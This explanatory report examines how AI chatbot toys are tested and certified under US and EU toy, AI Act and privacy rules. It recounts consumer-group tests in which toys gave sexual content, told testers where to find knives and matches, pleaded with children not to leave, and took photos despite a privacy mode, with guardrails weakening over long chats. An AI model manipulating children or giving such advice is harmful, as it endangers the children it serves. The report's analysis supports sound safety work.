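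The tester puts each piece that comes off into the cylinder, one at a time. The bear fails if even one piece, such as an eye, fits entirely inside, and passes if every piece sticks out of the top. Scraps of fabric, yarn and fuzz don't count.

Federal rules require the maker to submit enough toy bears for testing to give "a high degree of assurance" that the rest comply, but they don't set a number. A factory whose products vary may need to send more. If one bear fails, the maker can't rely on the others that passed and has to find the cause and deal with it before issuing a certificate.

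If a teddy bear passes, a parent knows that its eyes didn't come off during testing. But a pass doesn't rule out every choking hazard. Balloons, for example, are exempt from the small parts ban and need only a warning label.

### What makes the test informative

A parent can learn this much from the test because a bear's eye is easy to measure, bears from one production line are nearly identical, the stitching changes little after the sale, and a machine can imitate the way a toddler handles a toy. Speech differs from stitching on all four points, to varying degrees.

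Two technicians with the same cylinder will almost always agree on whether a toy's eye fits inside it. Some unsafe speech is nearly as easy to judge. If a child asks for matches and the toy names a kitchen drawer, most people would call that a failure. Whether other replies are acceptable depends on what came before them. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts a case from a University of Cambridge study in which a three-year-old told a toy, "I'm sad." The toy misheard the child, cheerfully called itself a happy little bot and invited a new topic. No word filter would flag that reply, and it would be harmless after almost any other remark.

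Common Sense Media judged 27 per cent of the AI toy outputs in its tests inappropriate for children. The category covered self-harm, risky advice and unsafe role play, so another panel could reach a different figure from the same transcripts.

This objection has limits, because the cylinder is itself a crude test of choking risk that uses one throat size for every child under three. A committee could write equally crude rules for speech, such as a ban on telling a child where to find matches, knives or medicines, and two assessors would mostly agree on whether a transcript broke them. Such rules would be worth having even though they would miss the sad three-year-old.

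Thresholds are harder to set without injury data. Feldman said in February 2026 that the CPSC had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring a child, but the agency counts physical injuries, so its figures wouldn't include a child who was frightened or misled.

Two bears' voices may be more alike than their eyes, because both bears usually use the same language model on the same servers. But a laboratory would need to sample conversations, which vary even between identical bears. Asking twelve bears the same question once each gives about as much information as asking one bear twelve times. By the logic of the federal sampling rule, this much variation calls for many more samples.

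Speech differs most from a toy's physical parts in its stability after sale. Drop and pull tests allow for an eye working loose with wear, but what a toy says can change overnight without anybody touching it. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. Changes can also be improvements. After U.S. PIRG published its tests of Kumma, the maker withdrew the bear and ran a safety audit. According to Hinduja, the relaunched bear had stopped giving instructions for lighting fires. The original results had been accurate, but they no longer described the toy on sale.

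The remaining category is foreseeable misuse. A toddler can misuse a bear in only a few ways, and laboratories have tests for most of them. An eye that survives a 15-pound pull will also survive a 5-pound one, so a single hard test covers all the gentler ones. Questions put to a talking toy can't be ranked this way. A toy might refuse a blunt question about matches and then answer a mild one about birthday candles. The length of the conversation also matters, since Kumma's guardrails held at first but broke down as the conversation went on.

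Adult testers can only guess what a five-year-old would say next, so the Cambridge researchers have a point in wanting makers to test toys with children before release. Adults or software would still have to probe a toy for its worst answers, because it would be wrong to ask children to do that.

### The new EU Toy Safety Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) replaces the 2009 toy directive. Its rules on notified bodies have applied since January 2026, but its safety requirements for toys apply only from 1 August 2030. Toys that reach the market under the old directive before then can stay on sale.

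The Regulation's preamble acknowledges that digital technology has created new hazards in toys. It leaves cybersecurity, privacy and "other hazards stemming from the incorporation of artificial intelligence" to other laws, among them the EU's AI Act, which has its own test for whether a toy counts as high-risk. The Regulation's detailed requirements therefore deal with physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. Their limits on the sound a toy makes cover only its loudness, to protect children's hearing.

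The preamble also states that the maker's safety assessment should consider, "where appropriate", any risk to mental health from a digitally connected toy. The European Parliament's *Toy safety*, a press release on the vote, presents this as a benefit of the new rules. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't impose duties by itself, so the effect depends on the law's articles.

EU toy safety law gives some support to the idea that a safe toy must not harm children's mental health. Article 5 forbids toys that present a risk to the "safety or health" of users in foreseeable use, and doesn't restrict health to the body. The hazards that Article 25 says an assessment must cover in particular are all physical or chemical, but the article also requires makers of toys that fall under the AI Act to consider children's particular vulnerabilities. National authorities can also act against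 a toy that endangers children even if it meets every detailed requirement. An authority could therefore plausibly order changes to a toy whose conversation harms children's mental health, but it would have to establish the harm without a standard test.

It is less clear whether anyone outside the company must check the conversation before sale. Under Article 26, a maker may assess its own toy only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements that its safety assessment has identified. On a literal reading, a maker that lists harmful conversation as a hazard would have to go to a notified body, because no harmonised standard covers that hazard. But the preamble's explanation of this rule mentions only the detailed requirements, and on that reading the maker could assess the toy itself. The literal reading would also, awkwardly, allow a maker that overlooks the hazard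 to avoid outside examination. A notified body must use reproducible procedures, and it would first have to invent them for conversation.

The Regulation also introduces a digital product passport, an online record that a parent or inspector can open through a code on the toy. It replaces the maker's declaration of conformity, and the maker must keep it up to date and available for ten years. It includes a link for reporting dangerous toys, which a parent who hears something alarming could use. But each passport describes a model of toy and relies on the maker's statement that the toy complies. Customs officers check that the passport's registration number and the product code match the official registry. Under the Regulation, a toy's release by customs is not proof of compliance.

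### Rules on security and rules on speech

EU radio equipment law also requires internet-connected toys to have safeguards for privacy and against fraud. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a toy with "social interactive features, such as speaking or filming" counts as an important product and needs an outside assessment unless its maker has applied suitable standards or a recognised certification scheme. A toy that can speak therefore faces stricter scrutiny, but that scrutiny concerns its security.

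The same is true of BSI's Kitemark for connected products, which a shopper might take for something broader. BSI offers this quality mark for products that meet ETSI EN 303 645, a standard that covers matters such as default passwords, software updates and how to report a vulnerability. These rules protect children from strangers who could break into a toy and talk through it, but they don't address what the toy's own language model says when everything is working as designed.

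### Who is writing a standard for conversation

The toy safety standards from ASTM, the European bodies and China do not appear to test what a toy says. BSI stated in May 2026 that no widely recognised framework yet addressed the safety, behavioural and developmental issues specific to AI in toys. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, reported in March that makers had not developed AI toys with children's psychological safety in mind.

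ASTM has made the most progress with F3463, a guide to the safety of all connected consumer products, not just toys. ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* announces a version with guidance on AI and quotes a member, Travis Norton, as saying that makers should assess the safety of a product that uses AI before selling it. This advice is sensible but doesn't specify what an assessor should ask a toy or which replies would fail it. As a guide, F3463 also offers information and options rather than setting requirements as F963 does.

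CPSC's *ASTM F15.75 Subcommittee on Connected Products* (2026), a notice for a June meeting, mentions possible revisions to F3463 for "new Artificial Intelligence safety plans". The subcommittee was still reviewing proposals in August, according to CPSC's *ASTM F15.75 F3463 Subcommittee on Connected Products* (2026). A different subcommittee is responsible for F963, the toy standard. ASTM International's *Subcommittee F15.22 on Toy Safety* lists several proposed revisions to that standard only by number, so it is unclear whether any of them concerns speech. The changes ASTM International highlighted in the latest edition concerned batteries, expanding materials, projectiles and sound levels.

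Even if the toy committee wrote a test for conversation, the CPSC might not enforce it. Feldman told the toy industry that the agency "is not a content regulator" and lacks authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm, or over physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" don't directly cause. He asked the industry to set AI standards that fit this view of the law. If a child is burned after a toy explains how to strike a match, one could argue that talking is part of how the toy operates, or that the match caused the burn. Feldman's speech doesn't settle which view the CPSC would take.

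In Europe, committees have to revise EN 71 anyway to fit the new Regulation, as a speaker explained at a seminar described in The Toy Association's *Toy Fair Safety Legislative Seminar Tackles Industry Impacting Issues*. They could in principle add a standard on conversation under the general duty to protect health, but the Regulation's detailed requirements contain no specific rule on speech to base it on.

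China revised its mandatory toy standards, the GB 6675 series, in November 2025. The newspaper report *玩具安全强制国标迎修订 新增10类有害物质限量要求* (韩, 2025) describes new limits for ten types of harmful substance and stricter rules on mechanical and fire hazards. An official compared the change to raising a pass mark from 60 to 90. The ministry spoke mostly of promoting AI toys, and encouraged toy makers and AI companies to work together to create hit products.

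A voluntary Chinese guideline, GDIDA's *儿童智能玩具场景化设计与产业化应用导则* (2025), comes somewhat closer. It covers children's smart toys and includes a part on testing them in realistic scenarios, which could involve talking to them. However, its stated purpose is to help designers and companies turn ideas into competitive products, and for safety it refers to existing standards such as GB 6675.

Two American efforts are at an earlier stage. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026) reported in March that the trade group was developing voluntary AI guidelines with its members and outside lawyers. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), would require federal agencies to produce a joint action plan with recommendations on possible standards and periodic independent reviews of AI toys, but would not set the standards itself.

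### The "more than 100" standards and tests

In November 2025 the campaign group Fairplay advised parents not to buy AI toys, shortly after U.S. PIRG reported that Kumma had given advice on matches and engaged in sexual conversation. The Toy Association replied that toys from responsible companies must meet more than 100 strict federal safety standards and tests, including COPPA. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) summarises the association's email, so the wording may be the reporter's.

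The Toy Association makes a narrower claim in its own standing statement. In the version it reaffirmed a month earlier, it says the more than 100 standards and tests ensure "the physical safety of children at play". It mentions COPPA separately, as part of online safety. It also cites, as "added reassurance" for parents, an ASTM standard with guidance on connected products.

The federal rules support the narrower version. CPSC lists them by product and hazard, with entries for small parts, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and rattles. Many rules apply only to certain products, so a plush bear doesn't have to pass the test for rattles. COPPA is a law about data, so it doesn't require anyone to test a toy before sale.

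The reply answers part of the criticism, since Fairplay objected to the amount of data these toys collect and COPPA is the relevant federal law. But Fairplay also objected that the toys encourage false trust and displace human company, and U.S. PIRG had just published what Kumma said about matches and sex. A toy could have all of these other faults and still comply with COPPA and every physical standard on the CPSC's list.

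## What testers heard from AI toys, with and without a seal

No standard requires makers to test what an AI toy says, so most of the public evidence comes from consumer groups, journalists and one small university study. The people talking to the toys were nearly always adults, and the largest round of tests by U.S. PIRG covered seven toys. This evidence shows what can go wrong, but it's a poor guide to how often that happens in ordinary play.

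### Three rounds of tests by U.S. PIRG

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund had looked at toys with microphones and cameras before, but its 2025 annual report was the first to cover toys with chatbots. Besides Kumma, Grok and the Miko 3, Murray and colleagues bought Robot MINI, a small robot from Little Learners that they could not test fully. They checked whether the toys would discuss sex or help a child find matches and knives, how the toys reacted when a tester said goodbye, and what controls parents had.

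Some makers had made their toys more cautious than a chatbot for adults, but the guardrails worked better in some toys than in others, and at times they failed completely. Some of Kumma's sexual conversations with testers lasted more than ten minutes (The National, 2025), and the bear introduced ideas that the testers had not brought up. A five-year-old probably wouldn't start such a conversation, but if a child came to the subject by accident, Kumma could have led them much further into it.

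Two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. It is harder to write a rule against this than against advice about matches, because each sentence may sound affectionate and contain no word a filter would look for.

The worst results in PIRG's second round of tests, published in December 2025, came from the Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit made by Alilo. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the toy discussed sexual topics in detail. Alilo sells the bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot.

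The third round, in November 2026, covered seven toys, including four that PIRG had tested the year before. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes most of the results, and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026) adds those for the Miko 3.

| Toy | PIRG's 2025 tests | PIRG's 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Long sexual conversations; advice on matches and knives | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
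| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Detailed sexual conversation | Sexually explicit answers again; told testers where to find dangerous items |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | Sometimes protested when testers ended a conversation | Protested less; parents can switch the chatbot off |
| Grok (Curio) | Turned away more questions than Kumma; recorded everything near it | Still listened whenever it was on |

A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs, one of the toys new to the tests, did about as badly as the bunny. It gave sexually explicit answers, listed ten places to look for knives, and, after warning about burns and advising care, explained how to light a match. The match answer would have been a good one for an adult, and software that scored replies by tone might have approved it. R.J. Cross, who led the research, blames the underlying models, which their developers designed for adults.

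PIRG also tested the Kamomo, a robotic pet from Ropet, which unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher. It did this even in Minor Mode, a setting that Ropet says prevents new photographs. The testers found this fault by using the toy. An auditor who read only Ropet's description of Minor Mode would have had no reason to object to it.

*Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News reporters, in their own tests, could easily coax Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, into graphic accounts of historical atrocities. Because they had to coax it, the result is weak evidence about ordinary play, but a curious eight-year-old could reach the same subject by asking about a war. The accounts may also have been accurate, in which case a check for factual errors would not have flagged them.

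### Guardrails that weaken

In 2025, Kumma's guardrails held at first but failed as the conversation went on. In 2026, the panda's and the bunny's safety filters also became less reliable the longer the testers talked.

Part of this could be simple accumulation. Suppose that a toy has the same small chance $p$ of giving a bad reply every time it speaks. The chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation of $n$ replies is then

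$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each reply independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent after ten replies and 63 per cent after a hundred. A tester who kept talking would see the toy behave well for a while and then fail, even though its guardrails had not weakened.

PIRG describes a worse problem, in which each reply becomes more likely to fail as the conversation goes on. One plausible reason is that the maker's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model works from. The model also works from its own earlier answers, so if the toy has already answered two slightly unsuitable questions, answering a third fits the pattern. To distinguish a rising failure rate from failures that accumulate at a constant rate, a tester would have to hold many long conversations and compare the failure rate in early replies with the rate in late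 ones.

Short test conversations make a toy look safer than it is in normal use, because children don't restart their toys between questions. A laboratory that asked the 2025 Kumma bear fifty awkward questions and restarted it after each one might have recorded mostly refusals.

Kumma's results in 2026 suggest that makers can do something about this. For example, they could add a separate filter that judges each reply on its own. A long conversation would not affect the filter, but it would miss replies that are bad only because of what came before them.

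### Why testers counted 27 per cent and parents reported 4

Common Sense Media tested three toys that were popular at the time: Curio's Grem, Bondu and the Miko 3. Its researchers set up child accounts with ages from 6 to 13 and spoke to the toys aloud. They asked specific questions about chosen situations for part of the testing and played freely for the rest. They judged the replies against the organisation's own rubric for what suits children of different ages.

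All three toys had guardrails around sensitive topics, which worked well in obvious cases. When a tester asked a question based on a crude stereotype, the reply often began by rejecting the stereotype. Even so, the researchers rated 27 per cent of the outputs inappropriate for children. Common Sense Media rated the risk of AI toys "unacceptable", though it based that rating as much on emotional attachment and data collection as on bad replies.

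Common Sense Media also polled parents, and only 4 per cent of those whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation compares this with its own figure of 27 per cent and concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report.

That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from these two numbers, because one is a share of replies and the other is a share of parents. If 27 per cent of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, about 96 per cent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one, and nearly every child with such a toy would hear one on the first day. The gap is therefore far wider than 23 points, and something other than inattentive parents must explain much of it.

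The choice of questions probably matters most. Testers ask about drugs, self-harm and danger to see how the toy handles them, while a child may mostly ask for jokes and stories about dogs. If one in a hundred of a child's remarks touched a sensitive subject, and the toy handled half of those badly, only 0.5 per cent of its replies would be inappropriate. After a hundred replies, though, about 39 per cent of children would have heard at least one inappropriate reply. A toy can therefore do badly in tests and sound fine on most days, yet still say something inappropriate to many children.

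Adult testers also differ from children in ways that both raise and lower the count. They can follow up a promising answer until the toy makes a mistake, which raises the count. They also speak clearly and finish their sentences, so they encounter fewer mistakes caused by mishearing, which lowers it. The youngest age on the test accounts was 6, but companies sell some AI toys for three-year-olds.

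In the poll, a third of parents whose children had used an AI toy weren't sure whether it had said anything inappropriate. To find out, a parent has to be in the room or read a transcript, which not every toy provides. Parents may also apply a looser standard than the rubric does. Common Sense Media counted inappropriate boundaries and unsafe role play, but a parent who overhears a robot begging a child to stay might find it sweet.

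The 4 per cent figure is shaky because it rests on so few people. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of the parents polled had bought an AI toy or were considering it. The poll covered 1,004 parents, so probably fewer than 500 had children who actually used one, and 4 per cent of that is fewer than 20 people.

Parents would want to know how often a toy says something unsuitable to an ordinary child in an ordinary week, but neither figure measures this. Adults can't estimate that rate by inventing questions, but toy companies that keep transcripts could do so by having independent reviewers read a random sample with the children's details removed.

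### The toy that misheard a sad child

In the University of Cambridge study, unlike the others, researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard and answered cheerfully.

The tests by adults probably wouldn't have found this failure, which began in speech recognition. The toy's guardrails didn't weaken, because nothing had triggered them.

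It would also be hard to find afterwards, because a transcript normally records the software's interpretation of the child's speech. A parent or auditor might see a meaningless phrase followed by a friendly reply, and could not tell that the child had been sad.

With 14 children, the study can show that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is. A problem that none of the 14 ran into could still affect nearly one child in five (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). One misheard sentence also doesn't prove that toys usually respond badly to sadness. The study is useful to anyone writing a test because it adds an item, how a toy responds to sadness, that adults hadn't thought of when they were asking about knives.

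### Two repairs

FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys within days of PIRG's first report on the Kumma bear. Veltman reports that OpenAI suspended the company. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by 12 December, about a month after PIRG's report, FoloToy had finished its internal audit and relaunched the bear, which was behaving better. The improvement seems to have lasted. A year after the first tests, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when PIRG's testers kept going.

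After PIRG's findings in December 2025, a spokesperson for Alilo, which has made educational toys since 2010, told NBC News that the company was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". PIRG tested Alilo's bunny again eleven months later and wrote that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". The bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. It also told a researcher where families usually keep plastic bags and suggested going to look for them, and it gave similar help with batteries, bleach and knives.

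Alilo had promised a review rather than a fix, and the bunny may have improved somewhat in between. PIRG says the guardrails broke down "eventually", so they evidently held for a time. But the 2025 Kumma's guardrails also held for a time, and nobody regards that toy as a success.

A parent reading the two companies' statements in December 2025 could not have told which toy would be safer a year later. Both companies said they were looking into the problem, and both did so internally. FoloToy also took the costlier step of withdrawing its products, which may have been a sign that it was serious. PIRG bought the toys again, talked to them at length, and found out which repair had worked.

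Some of Kumma's improvement may also be due to chance. PIRG had singled the bear out because it did so badly the first time. A toy's replies depend partly on chance, so the worst performer in one round will tend to do better in the next even if nobody fixes anything. The change in Kumma looks too large for luck alone, since it went from ten-minute sexual conversations to ending them. But outsiders can't tell whether new instructions, a new filter or a different model made the difference, so they can't tell what would undo it.

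### The Miko 3 and its seal

The Miko 3 is the best case for comparing what a seal certifies with what a toy says, because Miko has had kidSAFE's +COPPA certification for three years and testers have tested the robot several times. Miko markets it to children aged 5 to 10 as a companion that helps them express feelings and build confidence.

In December 2025, a month after PIRG published its first tests, Miko said in a press release that the seal confirmed its toys were "safe and privacy-compliant". "Privacy-compliant" roughly matches what kidSAFE certifies, but "safe" goes well beyond kidSAFE's published criteria, at least if a reader takes it to include the toys' conversation.

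Curio has answered criticism in the same way as Miko. When Education Week asked about Common Sense Media's assessment, which dealt largely with bad replies and emotional attachment, Curio's spokesperson spoke of "parent permission and control". The company also pointed to its work with an outside organisation, presumably one of the COPPA safe harbors, that takes part in a federal programme on children's online safety. Miko and the maker of Bondu did not respond to Education Week.

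U.S. senators warned in a letter of 16 December 2025 that AI toys were exposing children to inappropriate content, privacy risks and manipulative tactics to keep them engaged (U.S. Senate, 2025). In February 2026, senators turned to Miko. They had found that audio of its toys' replies was publicly accessible, and they wanted to know what kidSAFE had tested.

This finding concerned data, the seal's main subject. A toy may repeat what a child confides, so its stored replies can be sensitive even without the child's own voice. The gap may have opened after kidSAFE's last yearly review, or the reviewer may have checked that Miko had a security policy without trying to reach the files from outside. Even these innocent explanations wouldn't reassure a parent much. kidSAFE's published criteria require data security but don't specify how a reviewer checks it, so they don't answer the senators' question.

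The open files don't show that the Miko 3 said anything unsuitable. But a collection like that, if stored securely, would be better evidence about the robot's speech than any of the tests by adults, because it would contain what the toy said to children. A certifier that wanted to judge the robot's conversation could ask for a random sample of the files.

The robot did better in PIRG's November 2026 tests. Giella reports that it was less likely than before to protest when testers ended a conversation, and that parents could disable the chatbot altogether. The off switch is useful, but parents who use it are choosing to go without the chatbot.

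The following month Miko said in a statement to Newsweek, "Safety is where Miko leads." As evidence, the company said that its robot had outperformed leading general-purpose AI models in its internal child-safety benchmarks, that the robot was "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified", and that PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko as the platform with the most consistent guardrails.

These grounds vary widely in strength. The benchmarks are the maker's own, and general-purpose models are an easy comparison because nobody designed them for six-year-olds. The seal is independent of Miko, apart from the fee, but mostly concerns data. PIRG's finding supports Miko's claim best, because it is the only one of the three that clearly rests on outsiders talking to the robot. But it is only a ranking among seven toys, two of which had given sexually explicit answers, and PIRG did not recommend the toy. In the same article,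 Cross said that putting AI into products for children doesn't make sense, and warned parents that these toys are recording devices.

The robot may also have been consistent because its ordinary mode still had no memory between prompts, as in 2025. That would be a sensible design for a young child's toy, but a privacy programme has no particular reason to check for it.

Miko's robot carried the same kidSAFE seal in 2025, when it protested at goodbyes, and in 2026, when it did so less. A parent relying on the seal would not have learned of the change. kidSAFE may have pressed Miko for improvements in private, since certifiers say they do most of their useful work that way. PIRG publicly criticised the robot in 2025 and it behaved better in 2026, which suggests but doesn't prove that the criticism led to the improvement.

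### Why seven toys can't settle the question

The Miko 3 robot has a seal, and PIRG found it among the better toys. The two worst, a panda and a bunny, had no well-known certification. These results might seem to favour seals.

A short calculation shows how little this is worth. Suppose that the Miko 3 was the only sealed toy among PIRG's seven, and that seals have nothing to do with speech. If the two bad failures fell on toys at random, the chance that both would miss the Miko 3 is

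$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{7}{2}} = \frac{15}{21} \approx 71\%$$

So even if the seal had no effect, sealed toys would do this well most of the time. If Curio's Grok also counts as sealed, because of the company's work with an outside programme, the chance that neither failure would be in a sealed toy is still 48 per cent. Common Sense Media's 27 per cent doesn't help, because it pools replies from all three toys.

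Testers would learn more about the same seven toys by holding more conversations with them, but hardly anything about seals, because the comparison is between products and there would still be only seven. Suppose half of all unsealed toys fail a long conversation test and only a quarter of sealed ones do. To detect even a difference that large by the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm), researchers would need nearly 60 toys of each kind. The advocacy groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 counted a little over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, sealed and unsealed together.

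The toys would also have to be comparable. A company that pays for certification probably has more money than one that doesn't, and might also pay for a better model or more filters. In a raw comparison, the effects of that extra spending would look like effects of the seal. Researchers could match toys by price, language model and intended age, but each added criterion leaves fewer toys to compare. Several brands may also run on the same model with similar instructions, so ten of them could amount to two or three independent cases.

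Common Sense Media picked popular toys, and PIRG went back to toys it had already criticised, so neither sample was random. Both choices make sense for a group that wants to warn parents before Christmas. A fair test of seals would need to start from the certifiers' public product lists, find similar toys without a seal, and give every toy the same long conversations. The people scoring the replies would not know which toys were certified.

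## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act and AI management standards

EU toy safety law leaves most hazards of artificial intelligence to the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires much less of most others. For high-risk systems, lawmakers copied the approach of product safety law, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Before selling a system, the maker must show that it meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it.

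The European Commission classes two kinds of AI system as high-risk. One is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The other is AI intended for use in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit, education and law enforcement.

### From a technical file to a CE mark

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 requires the maker to meet the other seven, taking the state of the art into account. An AI toy's actual replies could be relevant to each of the seven in a different way.

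| Article | What the maker must have | Where a toy's replies come in |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks, including foreseeable misuse | Harmful replies belong on the list of risks, and the maker must test its measures against them |
| 10 | Suitable, well-managed data for training and testing | Only through the data behind them |
| 11 | A technical file that demonstrates compliance | As test reports |
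| 12 | Automatic logs of events | A log may point to a bad exchange without containing its words |
| 13 | Instructions on the system's abilities and limits | As stated accuracy and known faults |
| 14 | A way for people to oversee and stop the system | A parent may hear or read them |
| 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | As test results |

None of these articles sets the share of tested outputs that must be acceptable. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but leaves the maker to define them. It also requires the maker to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18.

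The maker gathers its evidence in the technical file, which must be clear enough for an authority or a notified body to judge compliance. Small and mid-sized companies, which probably include many toy makers, may use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

Article 43 sets out who assesses whether an AI system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, makers check their own quality management and technical documentation under a procedure called internal control, which requires no outside review. Makers of biometric systems, however, need a notified body unless they have followed harmonised standards. For toys and other regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the product's ordinary safety assessment.

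Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body first examines the technical file. It can get access to the training and test data, and may tell the maker to run more tests. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the assessors, the assessors must run their own. They might therefore spend a week talking to the product or never switch it on, depending on how convincing they find the maker's test report.

After the assessment, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Toys already carry that mark for physical safety, and it looks the same whether or not anyone has assessed the AI inside. A notified body's number beside the mark shows that a third party took part in the assessment, but not what it tested.

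### Later dates and one finished standard

These requirements don't apply to toys yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in toys and other products.

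A maker that lawfully puts even one unit of a model on the EU market before August 2028 can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the AI's design. This gives makers with doubts about their guardrails a reason to launch early.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate levels" into requirements an engineer can check. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing them at the Commission's request. In October 2025 they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if its public enquiry goes well, and to leave comments from the enquiry for the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The shortcut is understandable, since companies were facing a legal deadline with no standards to follow, but a first edition may contain faults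 that were already pointed out during the enquiry.

In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

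EN 18286 was the first standard to be ready. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Official Journal had cited it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each standard before it is cited. EN 18286 covers the quality management system of the organisation that provides the AI, so it has changed little so far for a toy's conversation, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that "This standard changes everything." Other standards in the planned set deal with accuracy and robustness.

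### Does an AI toy count as high-risk?

A toy's AI counts as high-risk only if toy law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component of the toy or a regulated product in its own right. The language model in a toy bear is part of the bear and isn't sold separately, so the argument is mostly about whether the model is a safety component.

A component can qualify because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of a component that doesn't qualify, because a poor recommendation wouldn't endanger anyone. The July amendments also exclude AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would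 endanger health and safety.

A talking bear's language model is meant to entertain, not to keep anyone safe, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The Commission's draft counts incorrect outputs as failures, which seems to cover a case where the guardrails fail and the bear tells a five-year-old how to strike a match. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, but U.S. PIRG's testers got such answers from toys on sale. A maker could argue that the model was working normally. The draft's examples don't resolve this, because they concern things like lift doors, cars and crop sprayers, where the AI controls a machine.

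The draft includes psychological harm, but its example is trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. A toy that cheerfully changes the subject when a child is sad would probably not cause harm that severe.

A separate filter that blocks dangerous replies is easier to classify, because its whole purpose is to prevent harm. If the filter uses AI, it looks like a safety component under the plain words of the definition. This gives companies a reason not to fit or advertise one. The maker determines what a component is for, so a company that advertises a child-safety filter brings its toy closer to the high-risk rules than a competitor that fits no filter. The competitor's toy should still qualify because of the harm it could cause if it fails, but an authority would have to establish that.

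Under the Commission's draft, a toy can "require" an outside assessment, and its AI can therefore be high-risk, even if the maker may assess the toy itself by following the right harmonised standards. The draft relies on the preamble to the new Toy Safety Regulation, under which a maker's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reads the draft in the same way. On this reading, almost any toy meets the condition about outside assessment, so whether its AI is high-risk depends on whether the AI is a safety component.

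That view may not last. The draft predates the final text of the July amendments, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under the amended Article 43, makers don't have to use a notified body, an outside assessor, just because a product contains high-risk AI. But they can assess such a product themselves only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 alone doesn't cover them all, so if the rules applied today, the maker of a high-risk talking bear would need a notified body. Once the missing standards are available, the maker could do the assessment itself, which may make it less independent even though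 the standards make it more exact.

Lawmakers foresaw that assessors would need to understand generative AI. The amended Act lists codes for what a notified body is competent to assess, and generative systems have their own code, separate from the codes for product types. A laboratory with expertise only in choking hazards therefore shouldn't qualify to assess what a talking toy bear says to a child.

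### When a toy isn't high-risk

If the bear's AI isn't a safety component, or if the Court decides that toy law doesn't require an outside assessment, Articles 8 to 15 don't apply. The maker then needs no technical file or declaration under the AI Act, but still has to follow toy, radio and data protection law and the Act's bans. One ban covers AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause them significant harm. In an extreme case, a toy that pleads with a child not to leave might fall under this ban.

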